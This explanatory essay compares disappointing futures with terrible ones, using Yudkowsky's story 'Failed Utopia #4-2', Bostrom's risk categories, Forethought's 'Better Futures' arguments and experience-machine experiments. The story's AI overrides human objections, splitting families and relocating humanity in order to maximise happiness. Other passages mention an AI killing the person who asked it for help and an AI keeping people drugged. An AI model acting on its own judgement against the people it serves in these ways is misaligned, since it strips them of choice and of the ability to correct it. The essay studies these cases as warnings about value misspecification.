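# Disappointing and frightening utopias, and the risk of fixing the wrong values in place

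## What "disappointing" and "frightening" mean here

Most writing about the far future concerns disasters such as extinction, permanent tyranny or suffering on a vast scale. Some concerns a different failure, in which people survive, prosper and feel content, but get only a small fraction of the good they could have had, because whoever shaped their world got its goals slightly wrong. The comparison between that outcome and a frightening future draws on several sources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote essays and stories in 2009 about what a good future would be like to live in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the ways in which humanity could lose its future. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote about why descriptions of utopia put people off. Forethought, a research organisation, published a series called "Better Futures" in 2025.

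A eutopia is a future that is about as good as anyone could achieve. A disappointing future is good or tolerable for those who live in it but achieves only a small part of what was possible. A terrible future is outright bad because of extinction, oppression or mass suffering. An unsettling future would frighten people today because it is unfamiliar, whether or not it is good.

### A failed utopia

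The running example is Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", published in January 2009. A man named Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell. He is younger, a fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is gone. The most beautiful woman he has ever met is with him, in tears, and tells him she was born five minutes ago. A withered figure appears and explains that it is an artificial intelligence. Its maker, a "wise fool", raised it for years and gave it one wish, that people should be happy, because he thought this wish contained all the others. He added 107 precautions, including that the machine must never want to lie and, above all, must never want to tamper with anyone's mind. The machine then grew up over about three hours.

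The AI has reversed ageing and put guards in the air that stop lethal violence. Any lesser injury will heal. It has also concluded that men and women can make each other somewhat happy but not as happy as possible, because each sex differs too much from what the other desires. Altering their minds would close the gap, but the AI does not want to do that. Instead, it has moved all the men to Mars, which it has made green and temperate, and all the women somewhere very far away, and has created a new kind of conscious companion to suit each sex. Stephen will not see his wife or daughter until the settlers have rebuilt enough technology to cross space. That will take decades, and the AI tells him that his wife will not stay faithful that long. It expects humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week.

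Stephen objects. The AI answers that it can predict every argument he will make, that it knows how people would have wished their machine to be, and that nothing in its programming makes it care. One precaution does work, and it requires the AI to end once ninety per cent of humanity has asked for its death. The count is roughly 89.8 per cent when Stephen adds his request. The AI's figure vanishes, but everything it has done remains. Stephen walks out into the Martian night, finds the Earth in the sky, and vomits on the new grass.

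The title shows that Yudkowsky regards this world as a failure, but it is less clear what kind. On the first night it is a catastrophe for nearly everyone, as the number of people who wish the AI dead shows. If the AI's forecast is right, the same people will soon be healthy, ageless and in love. The story gives little reason to doubt the forecast, since the AI does not want to lie. Many readers found that future appealing. One proposed the word "mehtopia" for any future much better than the present but much worse than it could be, then doubted that the story's world deserved even that name. Yudkowsky thought the word fitted.

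### Bad, or merely strange

A future can frighten people because it is bad or because it is strange. Yudkowsky's essay *Eutopia is Scary* isolates the fear of strangeness by imagining Benjamin Franklin brought from the eighteenth century to the early twenty-first. Franklin is probably smart and forward-looking enough to agree that life has improved, but Yudkowsky still expects him to be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". His fright would come from how unfamiliar the world had become, so it would not count against his judgement that life was better.

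In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky arranges imagined utopias along the same line, from conservative to radical. The conservative end is today's world with a limited set of improvements, which is clearly better than the present but inspires nobody. The radical end is a world that owes nothing to the present, which sounds more perfect but also "more scary in the usual ways". Whether a future is unsettling is therefore independent of whether it is disappointing. A future can be comfortable, familiar and far below what was possible, and nobody who previewed it would feel alarmed.

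In the story, Stephen has both fears at once. The low gravity, the two small moons and the perfect stranger are strange. Losing his wife and daughter without being asked is bad, and it would be just as bad if the AI had used two continents of the Earth instead of two planets. One rough test is whether the fear would last once the situation became familiar. The test can fail because people also get used to being wronged, and the AI has arranged Stephen's surroundings so that he will. If he were content a year later, that would not show that unfamiliarity was all he had to fear on the first night.

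### Whose disappointment it is

"Disappointing" implies a comparison that the people inside a disappointing future may be unable to make. In *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary of his essays on utopia, Yudkowsky advises anyone imagining an ideal world to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to it for a while, rather than the moment of hearing the good news. An end to work and streets of gold would delight a tired peasant at first, but he might enjoy them less two months later. Conversely, Stephen hears dreadful news on his first night, but a typical day some years later could be very pleasant.

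By that standard, the settlers on Mars may eventually have no complaint. The outcome disappoints an observer who knows what else the AI could have done. An AI that can end ageing and remake a planet in an afternoon could presumably have ended ageing without interfering in people's marriages.

This makes the concept less reliable than it first looks, because observers can be wrong. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for, and supposes that everyone could agree on one. He still sees a serious risk that people would choose a "dismally flawed" future because it seemed the most desirable at the time. If all of humanity can misjudge a future, an outsider can also be wrong to call a contented society a failure. Anyone who calls a future disappointing is making a claim about value and should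 explain what is missing.

### What "worse" can mean

Someone who calls one future worse than another may mean that it is worse to live in, that it loses more of what was possible, or that people now should put more effort into preventing it. A future can be worse in one of these senses without being worse in the others.

An outcome can cause great misery without permanently reducing humanity's potential, and the reverse is also possible. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, discusses a "Nazi-style Reich" that lasts for a decade. He calls it extremely horrible but classes it as an "endurable" global risk, since humanity could eventually recover. Life on the story's Mars would be incomparably better than life under such a regime. Yet if the Martian arrangement lasted for ever and closed off something much better, the loss to the future would be far greater than that from ten years of tyranny.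 *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for an existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that disasters which cause mass suffering without extinction fall into a lesser class. The objection has force against anyone who takes "existential" to mean "worst", but less against the distinction itself, which concerns whether a loss is permanent rather than how much suffering it involves. Bostrom's definition also covers anything short of extinction that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential.

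To compare losses, Forethought uses a scale on which extinction has the value 0 and the best feasible future has the value 1. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a eutopia is any future that scores at least 0.9. A disappointing future might score 0.2, while a future full of suffering could score below 0. On this scale, a terrible future is always a greater loss than a disappointing one.

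The size of a loss is only part of what decides where effort should go. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) divides the prospects of the future into two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future given that humanity survives. Their product is roughly the expected value of the future, and improving either one is worth more where there is more room to improve.

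Some invented figures show how the ranking can change. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, a terrible future worth 0 has a probability of 5 per cent, and a disappointing future worth 0.2 has a probability of 50 per cent. The terrible future would lose 1 relative to the best and the disappointing one would lose 0.8. But the expected loss is 0.05 from the terrible future and 0.4 from the disappointing one, which is eight times as much. Now suppose a given effort could either halve the probability of the terrible future or cut that of the disappointing one by a hundredth of its size, with the freed probability going to the best feasible future. The effort would gain 0.025 against the terrible future and 0.004 against the disappointing one, which puts the terrible future first again. So a person can consistently hold that terrible futures are worse to live in and lose more, but that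 disappointing ones still deserve more work now, or the reverse. The actual numbers remain in dispute.

### Where a disappointing future falls in Bostrom's categories

Bostrom has twice classified the ways the future could be lost, first in 2002 and again in 2013. His 2002 names allude to T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and to the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. By "posthumanity" he means a society of beings greatly enhanced by technology, with longer lives and greater capacities. The last column below matches the 2002 classes to the 2013 ones by their definitions and examples.

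| Class of 2002 | What happens | Nearest class of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | Human extinction |
| Crunch | Human life goes on, but can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable" | Flawed realization, mainly its "unconsummated" form |
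| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then drifts irrevocably away from the things people value | Flawed realization in its "ephemeral" form, or subsequent ruination |

The later scheme classifies outcomes by technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that is feasible. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, humanity reaches it, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value can come about, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this afterwards. Subsequent ruination covers a good start that later events permanently destroy.

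A disappointing future fits most naturally under unconsummated realization, in which humanity has mature technology but fails to put it to good use. Bostrom's examples include a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, many minds that are far less happy than they could have been, and many very happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient. The last is the closest to the story.

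Comfort does not determine the category, though. Bostrom lists Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are drugged and cheerful, as a crunch rather than a shriek because its world government halts progress. The same cause can also fall into different categories. A badly programmed superintelligence is a bang if its goals lead it to wipe out humanity, and a shriek if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals in a world that continues.

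These classes do not separate disappointing futures from terrible ones. The shrieks include a repressive global regime. Bostrom's flawed realization class includes both vast numbers of happy minds and a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology left unused. He mentions that the scale of severity could extend to "hellish" states much worse than death, but he does not explore them. His scheme therefore sorts futures by lost potential and is little help in judging which would be worse to live in. He also notes that the classes that matter here, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, depend on moral judgement, whereas purely descriptive criteria identify extinction and stagnation.

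The term "existential catastrophe" is also used in different ways. Bostrom could well apply it to a future permanently limited to a tenth of the possible value, since a tenth is a small part. Moorhouse and MacAskill reserve the term for futures of near-zero value, so they would count the same future as survival with poor flourishing.

### Value specification and lock-in

Value specification means stating or teaching the goals that a powerful system or institution will pursue. It can go wrong when people convey their goals badly. In one of Bostrom's examples, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Specification can also go wrong when people want the wrong things, as with the reliable genie, who delivers exactly the future they chose.

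Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might secure a regime so well that nobody could overthrow it. Lock-in makes a mistake impossible to correct, but "Failed Utopia #4-2" is hard to classify. The AI has gone and nobody is keeping the settlers on Mars. In a few decades they could build ships and undo the separation, but if the forecast was right, few of them will want to by then.

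## The case that a disappointing future is the greater loss

A terrible future is always a greater loss than a disappointing one on Forethought's scale, so the case for putting disappointing futures first rests on expected loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity is closer to the best it could do on surviving than on flourishing, which would leave more to gain from flourishing. That holds only if many futures that look excellent to us now have low scores, and most of *No Easy Eutopia* is an argument that they do.

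The essay compares reaching a good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew may arrive because the island is large and close, or because they navigate well. The essay covers only the island's size. People could reach even a tiny island if they came to agree on the right values, or if those who held them made good bargains with everyone else. So even if few possible futures are good, that alone does not make a disappointing one likely.

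### Measuring value with gambles

Saying that one future is twice as good as another requires a unit of goodness, which Moorhouse and MacAskill get from choices under risk. Suppose the options are future A for certain, or a coin toss between future B and near-term extinction. B is worth exactly twice as much as A if the two options are equally good, and more than twice as much if the coin toss is better.

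The same method gives every future a score, with extinction fixed at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A future therefore scores 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction.

This works only for moral views that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for representing a ranking of gambles by numbers:

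- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, at the same probability, into both sides of a comparison leaves the ranking as it was.

Someone who thinks that certain futures cannot be compared cannot use the scale. Neither can someone who would refuse any risk of extinction, however small, in exchange for any improvement on a good life, because the scale assumes continuity, which rules out that attitude. People who are not consequentialists can use it, since they can rank outcomes this way and still believe that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome.

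On this measure, a mostly-great future is one that scores at least 0.5. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a eutopia that scores 0.9 and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is worth 0.54, so it beats a guarantee of any future that is not mostly great. If many apparently wonderful futures score below 0.5, the measure has the uncomfortable implication that people should hope for the gamble instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not find this intuitively obvious, and they grant that the rejected futures would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms".

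In its summary of the essay, Forethought poses a starker choice between a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", a free and happy society, and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance that humanity dies out in a few hundred years. Forethought reports a strong intuition in favour of the guarantee but calls that intuition mistaken. Extinction would come too late to kill anyone now alive, so the choice depends mainly on how much it matters that later people never exist, and on how good their lives would have been.

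### What common-sense utopia could lack

In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they prefer, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They do not suffer needlessly. They can do almost anything that harms nobody else, and can choose among many cultures and groups. Science and technology advance without endangering the world. People cooperate and bargain instead of going to war. They have stopped and reversed the damage to the environment, so Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

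Many people would say that a society like this has done nearly all that a society can do. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that, given abundance and freedom, it does not much matter what people choose to do with them. They doubt this view partly because, since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and savage punishment, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. People today may also be failing to see serious wrongs. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. People with very different moral views also see disaster around them. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, a cosmopolitan sees millions of children dead from easily preventable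 diseases, and a socialist sees extreme inequality and alienated workers.

The history is good evidence that a society can commit a grave wrong without noticing. It is weaker evidence against common-sense utopia, which is described as free of poverty, war and most animal suffering. The essay's argument therefore depends on flaws in that utopia that would persist despite abundance and that the inhabitants would not feel.

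Population size is the easiest of these to overlook, since nobody misses people who were never born. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times as valuable as a single flourishing solar system. How much more valuable depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing is above some positive threshold, and subtracts value to the extent that it is below. Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing.

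The total view and a critical-level view can rank the same two worlds in opposite order. Suppose one world has 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another has 100 trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, the larger world is 50 times as good. With a critical level of 10, the smaller world is very good and the larger one is worse than having nobody at all. Short lives raise the same difficulty, since a future full of happy digital beings that run for one task and then shut down could have negative value on a critical-level view.

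Common-sense utopia could also go wrong in how it treats digital minds, even though its description says that they suffer very little. If people own them as they now own software, these minds may be far worse off than they could have been, and they may vastly outnumber biological people. Owning a being with moral status may be wrong even if it enjoys its work. Switching such a being off, or changing its weights (the numbers that determine how an AI system behaves) too much, may amount to killing it. But giving digital minds full voting rights is also risky, because if they multiplied faster than humans, they would soon control most of society. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might regard this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that decision-makers might reach convenient answers to these questions through motivated reasoning,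 perhaps helped by AI advisers biased by their training.

A society can also hold the wrong theory of what makes a life go well. Hedonists say that only conscious experience counts. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, while preference theorists say that people do well when they get what they want. The disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, health and education help people according to all three theories. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of being would have to choose between them. It might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow, and an objective-list theorist would see almost nothing of value there. A hedonist, however, would think that a future full of striving, discovery and love wasted huge resources that could have supported bliss. The AI in Yudkowsky's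 story made this kind of choice when it set out to make people happy and took little account of what else they cared about.

A bad allocation of outer space is the flaw that happy residents of Earth might be least likely to notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first periods of settlement to capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available, and they think settlement could begin within years or decades if AI drives an industrial explosion. If resources went to whoever arrived first, a tiny group could end up with them. If everyone received an equal share but had little scope for trade, resources could stay with people who had no use for them, or who would waste them or do harm with them. Some environmentalists would call any widespread settlement a catastrophe and would keep most of the reachable cosmos as a nature reserve, which would itself be a catastrophe to people who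 think a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many further mistakes, such as banning the most valuable goods or filling the future with identical lives. They model value as a product of many factors, so one low factor is enough to make the total value low. They argue that there is often no safe option, because a choice that is best on one reasonable view loses most of the value on another. They do not claim to know the right answer to any of these questions.

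These flaws depend on rival moral theories, so common-sense utopia cannot have all of them at once. If the total view is correct, a hundred billion people may be far too few, but on a critical-level view a small population with excellent lives may be close to ideal. The examples show that the description is too short to guarantee a high score, but not that the score is low, and Forethought's preference for a 10 per cent gamble requires a score below 0.1.

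Explaining why common-sense utopia feels so close to perfect doesn't help the case much either. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest something like the hedonic treadmill. People believe that one more improvement would make life nearly ideal, then they get it and raise their standards. After living in common-sense utopia for a while, they might see how far it fell short. But people who raise their standards after every improvement would presumably do so in a eutopia too, so their dissatisfaction would be poor evidence of a real shortfall. Moorhouse and MacAskill also allow for the opposite case, in which people engineer their own and their children's preferences until "tragically mediocre" conditions satisfy them completely, so satisfaction would be poor evidence that a society had not fallen short.

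### Views on which value grows with resources

The low scores come mainly from what Moorhouse and MacAskill call linear views. On these views, the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available, without limit. Total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, is the familiar example. On a linear view, two similar galaxies can support twice as much good as one, and what happens in the first doesn't affect the value of what happens in the second.

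Linear views are "fussy", meaning that, by their standards, very few futures come close to the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition assumes that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it may be. A moral view is fussy if mostly-great futures would then have a probability below, say, 1 per cent.

One reason is scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that humanity could affect at 20 billion. If the other galaxies would not otherwise serve extremely good ends, an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. They give no source for the 20 billion figure, but the fraction would still be negligible if the true number were a hundred times smaller. Common-sense utopia would achieve even less, because they treat it as confined to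 the solar system.

To make the future mostly great, people would have to put the galaxies to the right use as well as reach them. On a linear view, a future's score is roughly the share of resources people use multiplied by how well they use them, compared with the best possible use. A civilisation that settled 70 per cent of the galaxies and used them 70 per cent as well as possible would score 0.49 and just miss being mostly great.

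Seventy per cent may be far too optimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the value that people get per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme cases lie far above the rest. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers are distributed this way, and the benefits per dollar of health programmes in poor countries seem to be too. Experiences may follow the same pattern. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said of his epilepsy that a few seconds of its bliss might be worth ten years. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men exaggerated, but they also cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

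Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and a larger or more complex mind might be capable of far better experiences than either. On a linear view, each parcel of resources adds value independently, so there must be a best way to arrange a parcel, and the ideal future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. It might be a planet with a very long history, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If only a small fraction of possible uses are even half as good as the best one, almost any civilisation that has not searched for the best use will waste most of its resources.

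The evidence for this step is thin. People's memories of intense experiences are weak evidence of how much value a civilisation could get from a given amount of matter or energy, and the distribution of wealth is weaker evidence still. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that uncertainty is enough for their argument. If there is a modest chance that the best uses are a million times better than ordinary ones, the expected value of the best uses is already far above the ordinary level. The conclusion also does not require a gap that large, only that most uses people would choose for other reasons achieve less than half of what the best use would.

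On a linear view, common-sense utopia scores so close to 0 that ending up there would lose practically as much value as extinction. If a permanent common-sense utopia is ten times as likely as extinction, it therefore accounts for about ten times the expected loss, however pleasant it would be to live in. This also makes the distinction between surviving and flourishing harder to maintain, because a linear view, taken literally, would make a permanent common-sense utopia an existential catastrophe in Forethought's sense, alongside extinction.

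### The fanaticism objection

Philosophers call a moral view fanatical if it favours a tiny chance of an enormous good over the certainty of a very large one. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves raise this objection to linear views. They imagine a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the second option is vastly better.

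By their figures, a 0.001 per cent chance of a future that scores 0.9 has an expected value of 0.000009. That is about 180,000 times the score of an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way, and common-sense utopia is much smaller than that. A chance of about one in 18 billion of a near-best future would be enough to match even the galaxy-wide society. A result this extreme would lead most people to suspect a mistake in the premises.

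Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that linear views can seem fanatical, and they do not defend this gamble. They treat the apparent fanaticism as a reason to consider views on which value has an upper limit, but argue that most of those views are also fussy and that the few easygoing ones have serious faults. If they are right, giving up linear views does not greatly widen the range of futures that count as very good.

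This reply supports the claim that great futures are rare better than it supports the low score for common-sense utopia. On one of the essay's bounded views, common-sense utopia is mostly great by assumption, and other futures fall short because of a tiny quantity of suffering somewhere in a civilisation that spans the universe. Someone who held that view could agree that very few futures are mostly great and still choose common-sense utopia over Forethought's 10 per cent gamble, because a score of at least 0.5 is better than 0.1. The more startling preferences therefore still depend on linear views, or on some other specific reason to give common-sense utopia a low score.

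Someone could also resist this argument by accepting that a eutopia is billions of times as good as common-sense utopia, but holding that it is wrong to risk everyone's future for it, since ranking outcomes does not settle which acts are right. Practical work on better futures need not involve that risk. People can try to secure a fair division of space resources, or decent treatment of digital minds, without making extinction more likely.

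### Later criticism

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a series of questions and answers on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, Moorhouse himself identified a problem with the scale, which he called a "missing mood". The score is only a ratio, so a future that scores a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could be wildly better than the present, even though its score makes it sound barren. All the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real. This doesn't change the calculation of how much would be lost, but it is a reason not to describe common-sense utopia as a tragedy without also saying what the people in it would have.

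Moorhouse made a larger concession in the same thread. A person may care little about scale and think the future great as long as their own part of it goes well and nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. He thinks such views may be harder to maintain than they first appear, but "not totally doomed". Anyone who holds one has little reason to be troubled by the 20 billion galaxies.

Another participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target and asked why anyone should aim for it. The series itself expresses doubt that humanity will get there. If most attempts will miss, people might do better to make society improve reliably and settle for a very good future that is fairly easy to reach. The strength of this objection again depends on whether value is linear. On a linear view, raising the chance of a eutopia by one in a million is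 worth more than common-sense utopia, so even a nearly hopeless attempt can be the better choice. On a view that gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.8, steady improvement looks much more sensible.

A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the version of Forethought's summary posted on the forum LessWrong, doubted that these moral questions matter in practice yet. The commenter works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would do the same work whatever the answers were. They argued that if people solve alignment and well-intentioned people control the resulting systems, humanity can take its time over the moral questions in a "Long Reflection", an idea they credit to the philosopher Toby Ord. The person who replied defended the questions as important but called the work exploratory and admitted that its tractability was "still unclear".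 That admission matters because a large expected loss is a reason to act only if somebody can reduce it.

The same commenter thought that some of the hard questions might have an easy answer. Perhaps the best future for minds like ours is a universe full of computers that simulate thinking beings, each in its own fantasy world. This suggestion illustrates the problem it was meant to solve, because it would use nearly all the matter within reach for one very specific purpose. Someone who wanted to keep most of the cosmos wild would be appalled, and an objective-list theorist who thought that friendship and knowledge require a shared world might be too.

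The most serious gap in the case is that it leaves out futures worse than extinction. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued that future people may differ so much from people today that the expected value of the future is roughly neutral, and asked why the series assumes it is positive. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely or unimportant. But a future that scores −1 loses twice as much as extinction does, and one that scores −10 loses eleven times as much. Without an estimate of how likely negative futures are, nobody can conclude that disappointing futures account for most of the expected loss.

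## The case that terrible futures are worse and a flawed utopia is good enough

A comfortable but limited future looks bad if we ignore futures worse than extinction, because we can then compare it only with extinction and with something better. People who would settle for such a future have three separate arguments, which conflict in places. The first is that free, safe and happy people lack little of importance. The second is that value has an upper limit and even a modest utopia comes close to it. The third is that suffering matters so much more than missed happiness that avoiding terrible futures comes first.

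### Free, safe and happy

The most natural defence of common-sense utopia is easygoing liberalism, the view that abundance and freedom are enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine an easygoing liberal who grants that many moral views require things a rich society might not provide. Religious conservatives, for example, may fear that further progress will continue to break up traditional ways of life. The easygoing liberal doesn't share these requirements. If poverty and oppression tend to disappear as societies grow richer and learn more, humanity could reach a very good future without anyone aiming at a more specific ideal.

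This argument addresses some of the possible flaws in common-sense utopia, but not all of them. An easygoing liberal can accept a small population or empty galaxies, since neither makes anyone less free or less happy. The ownership of digital minds is harder to dismiss, because if those minds count as people, a society that owns them has failed by the liberal's own standard.

A person can also welcome a modest utopia without thinking it is close to the best possible future. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky describes a fairly conservative future that he would find exciting compared with today, although he thinks people could do better.

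Many readers of Yudkowsky's story took a similar attitude to a much stranger world. One struggled to find any reason to prefer the present. Another thought the fair comparison was with life today averaged over all of humanity, including the poorest regions, or with an AI that destroys everyone. Yudkowsky said he would probably press a button that swapped the present for his failed utopia, because people are dying now and the new world would allow more time to build a better AI. He was still shocked by how many readers defended it. He suspected them of being contrarian, and wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia "before people stopped trying to defend it".

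Other readers thought the defenders had forgotten what the settlers would lose. One expected to still miss a father on the other planet, however perfect the new companion was. Another said people ignored how far the story's world fell short of a real utopia because they had never had a real one to lose.

Most of the defenders compared the story's future with the present or with extinction. Someone can prefer it to both and still rate it far below the best feasible future. Yudkowsky's own reason for pressing the button depends partly on Mars being a stage on the way to something better, so it would be much weaker if nobody ever left that stage.

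### Would people refuse artificial happiness?

Much of the resistance to comfortable futures comes from a feeling that happiness is worth less if someone else has arranged it. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of a similar feeling, an imaginary machine that gives people any experiences they want, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. Users don't remember plugging in, so everything feels real. If wellbeing depends only on how life feels, a person with an ordinary life should want to plug in.

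Most people refuse to enter the machine, and philosophers long treated this as a nearly conclusive argument against hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions a partial list of 28 scholars who wrote that the thought experiment refutes it. But people may refuse because of status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. In 1994, Kolber suggested checking this by asking people to imagine that they are already in the machine and can leave.

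The philosopher Felipe De Brigard ran this test in 2010, with about 24 students for each version of the question. In one version, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison. In another, the student was really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and a third version didn't describe the student's real life. Only 3 of the 24 students given the prison version (13 per cent) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this figure as the result of the reversed experiment in general, but a person can value reality highly and still not want to go to prison for it.

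The other two versions are more informative. The artist's life in Monaco attracted students about as much as the life with no description. De Brigard thought this was because students wanted pleasure but also wanted their lives to stay the same. When he added to the third version that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith, who criticised De Brigard's small samples, ran a similar test on a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

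De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original question, so his results can't show how much reversing it changed their answers. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven versions each, including Nozick's original. On the original, 66 of 79 students, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the thought experiment, such as worrying that the machine would malfunction when it is assumed to work perfectly.

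Weijers then tried to remove the biases one at a time. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, gives the size of each step:

- Removing irrelevant details raised the share who chose the machine by 16 percentage points.
- Asking what a stranger should do, instead of the student, raised it by another 12.
- Saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine raised it by a final 12.

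In the last version, 55 per cent chose the machine. Status quo bias can't explain the whole shift. The step aimed most directly at it accounts for 12 of the 40 percentage points. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to the familiar, but the irrelevant details still made the largest single difference. Weijers concluded that his least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

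Smith suggested instead that people who refuse to leave a familiar life may be holding on to particular things they have good reason to value, especially other people. To test how much relationships matter, Weijers put a cleaner version of Nozick's question to 140 Americans online, and 42 per cent thought accepting the machine would be best for them. He then asked 101 people to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could never be reached again. Acceptance rose to 68 per cent, although both groups were told to ignore the effects on anyone else.

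This result helps explain Stephen's distress at losing his wife and daughter, which he would have good reason to feel even without any status quo bias. Common-sense utopia would not take anyone's family away, so this complaint doesn't apply to it.

People still preferred reality in some of the tests. Rowland asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, only one of them in contact with reality, and over 90 per cent recommended the real one. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that choosing reality sacrifices nothing when the pleasure is equal, so even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters should choose it. The result is weak evidence about how much happiness people would give up for reality.

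In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) restates his case and adds that people might also refuse because they are averse to risk. The experiments weaken the claim that people reject artificial happiness because they can see it is worthless. But they don't show that artificial happiness is enough, because nearly half of the students still chose reality in the version designed to remove the bias.

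### A drugged humanity or none

In a similar disagreement online about AI alignment, one writer thought that researchers were unlikely to solve alignment in time and suggested having a less ambitious target ready. One example, offered as a parable rather than a proposal, was an AI that keeps humanity alive but drugged into mindless pleasure. The writer argued that if a fire is coming soon, a simple system that gives people time to leave the building is better than a perfect sprinkler system that can't be finished in time.

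One commenter would have preferred extinction to permanent sedation, which "wouldn't be an acceptable life". The commenter suggested that an AI might instead use drugs to keep people mentally stable, with a few normal peaks of pleasure, and mentioned Yudkowsky's story as a failure that could be preferable to extinction. So even this commenter would accept a flawed utopia if its people still had something like a normal mental life.

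An experiment by Hindriks and Douven suggests that such details affect people's answers. When they replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact, the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A person who takes the pill can still have real friends and do real work, unlike someone in a stupor, so the result doesn't support the drugged future. But it does suggest that some people object to the machine because they would lose contact with the world, rather than because their feelings would be artificial.

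The commenter also questioned whether a modest goal would be easier to achieve, because an advanced AI might rewrite its own code, and without perfect alignment nobody could be sure that it would deliver even the drugged future. The author replied that an AI would try to keep its goals stable, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve the original ones. Even if that is true, people would still have to give it the right modest goal.

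### When contentment proves little

Easygoing liberalism relies on people's satisfaction as a sign that nothing important is missing. But if preferences can be engineered, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, a regime could make people satisfied by changing what they want instead of improving their lives.

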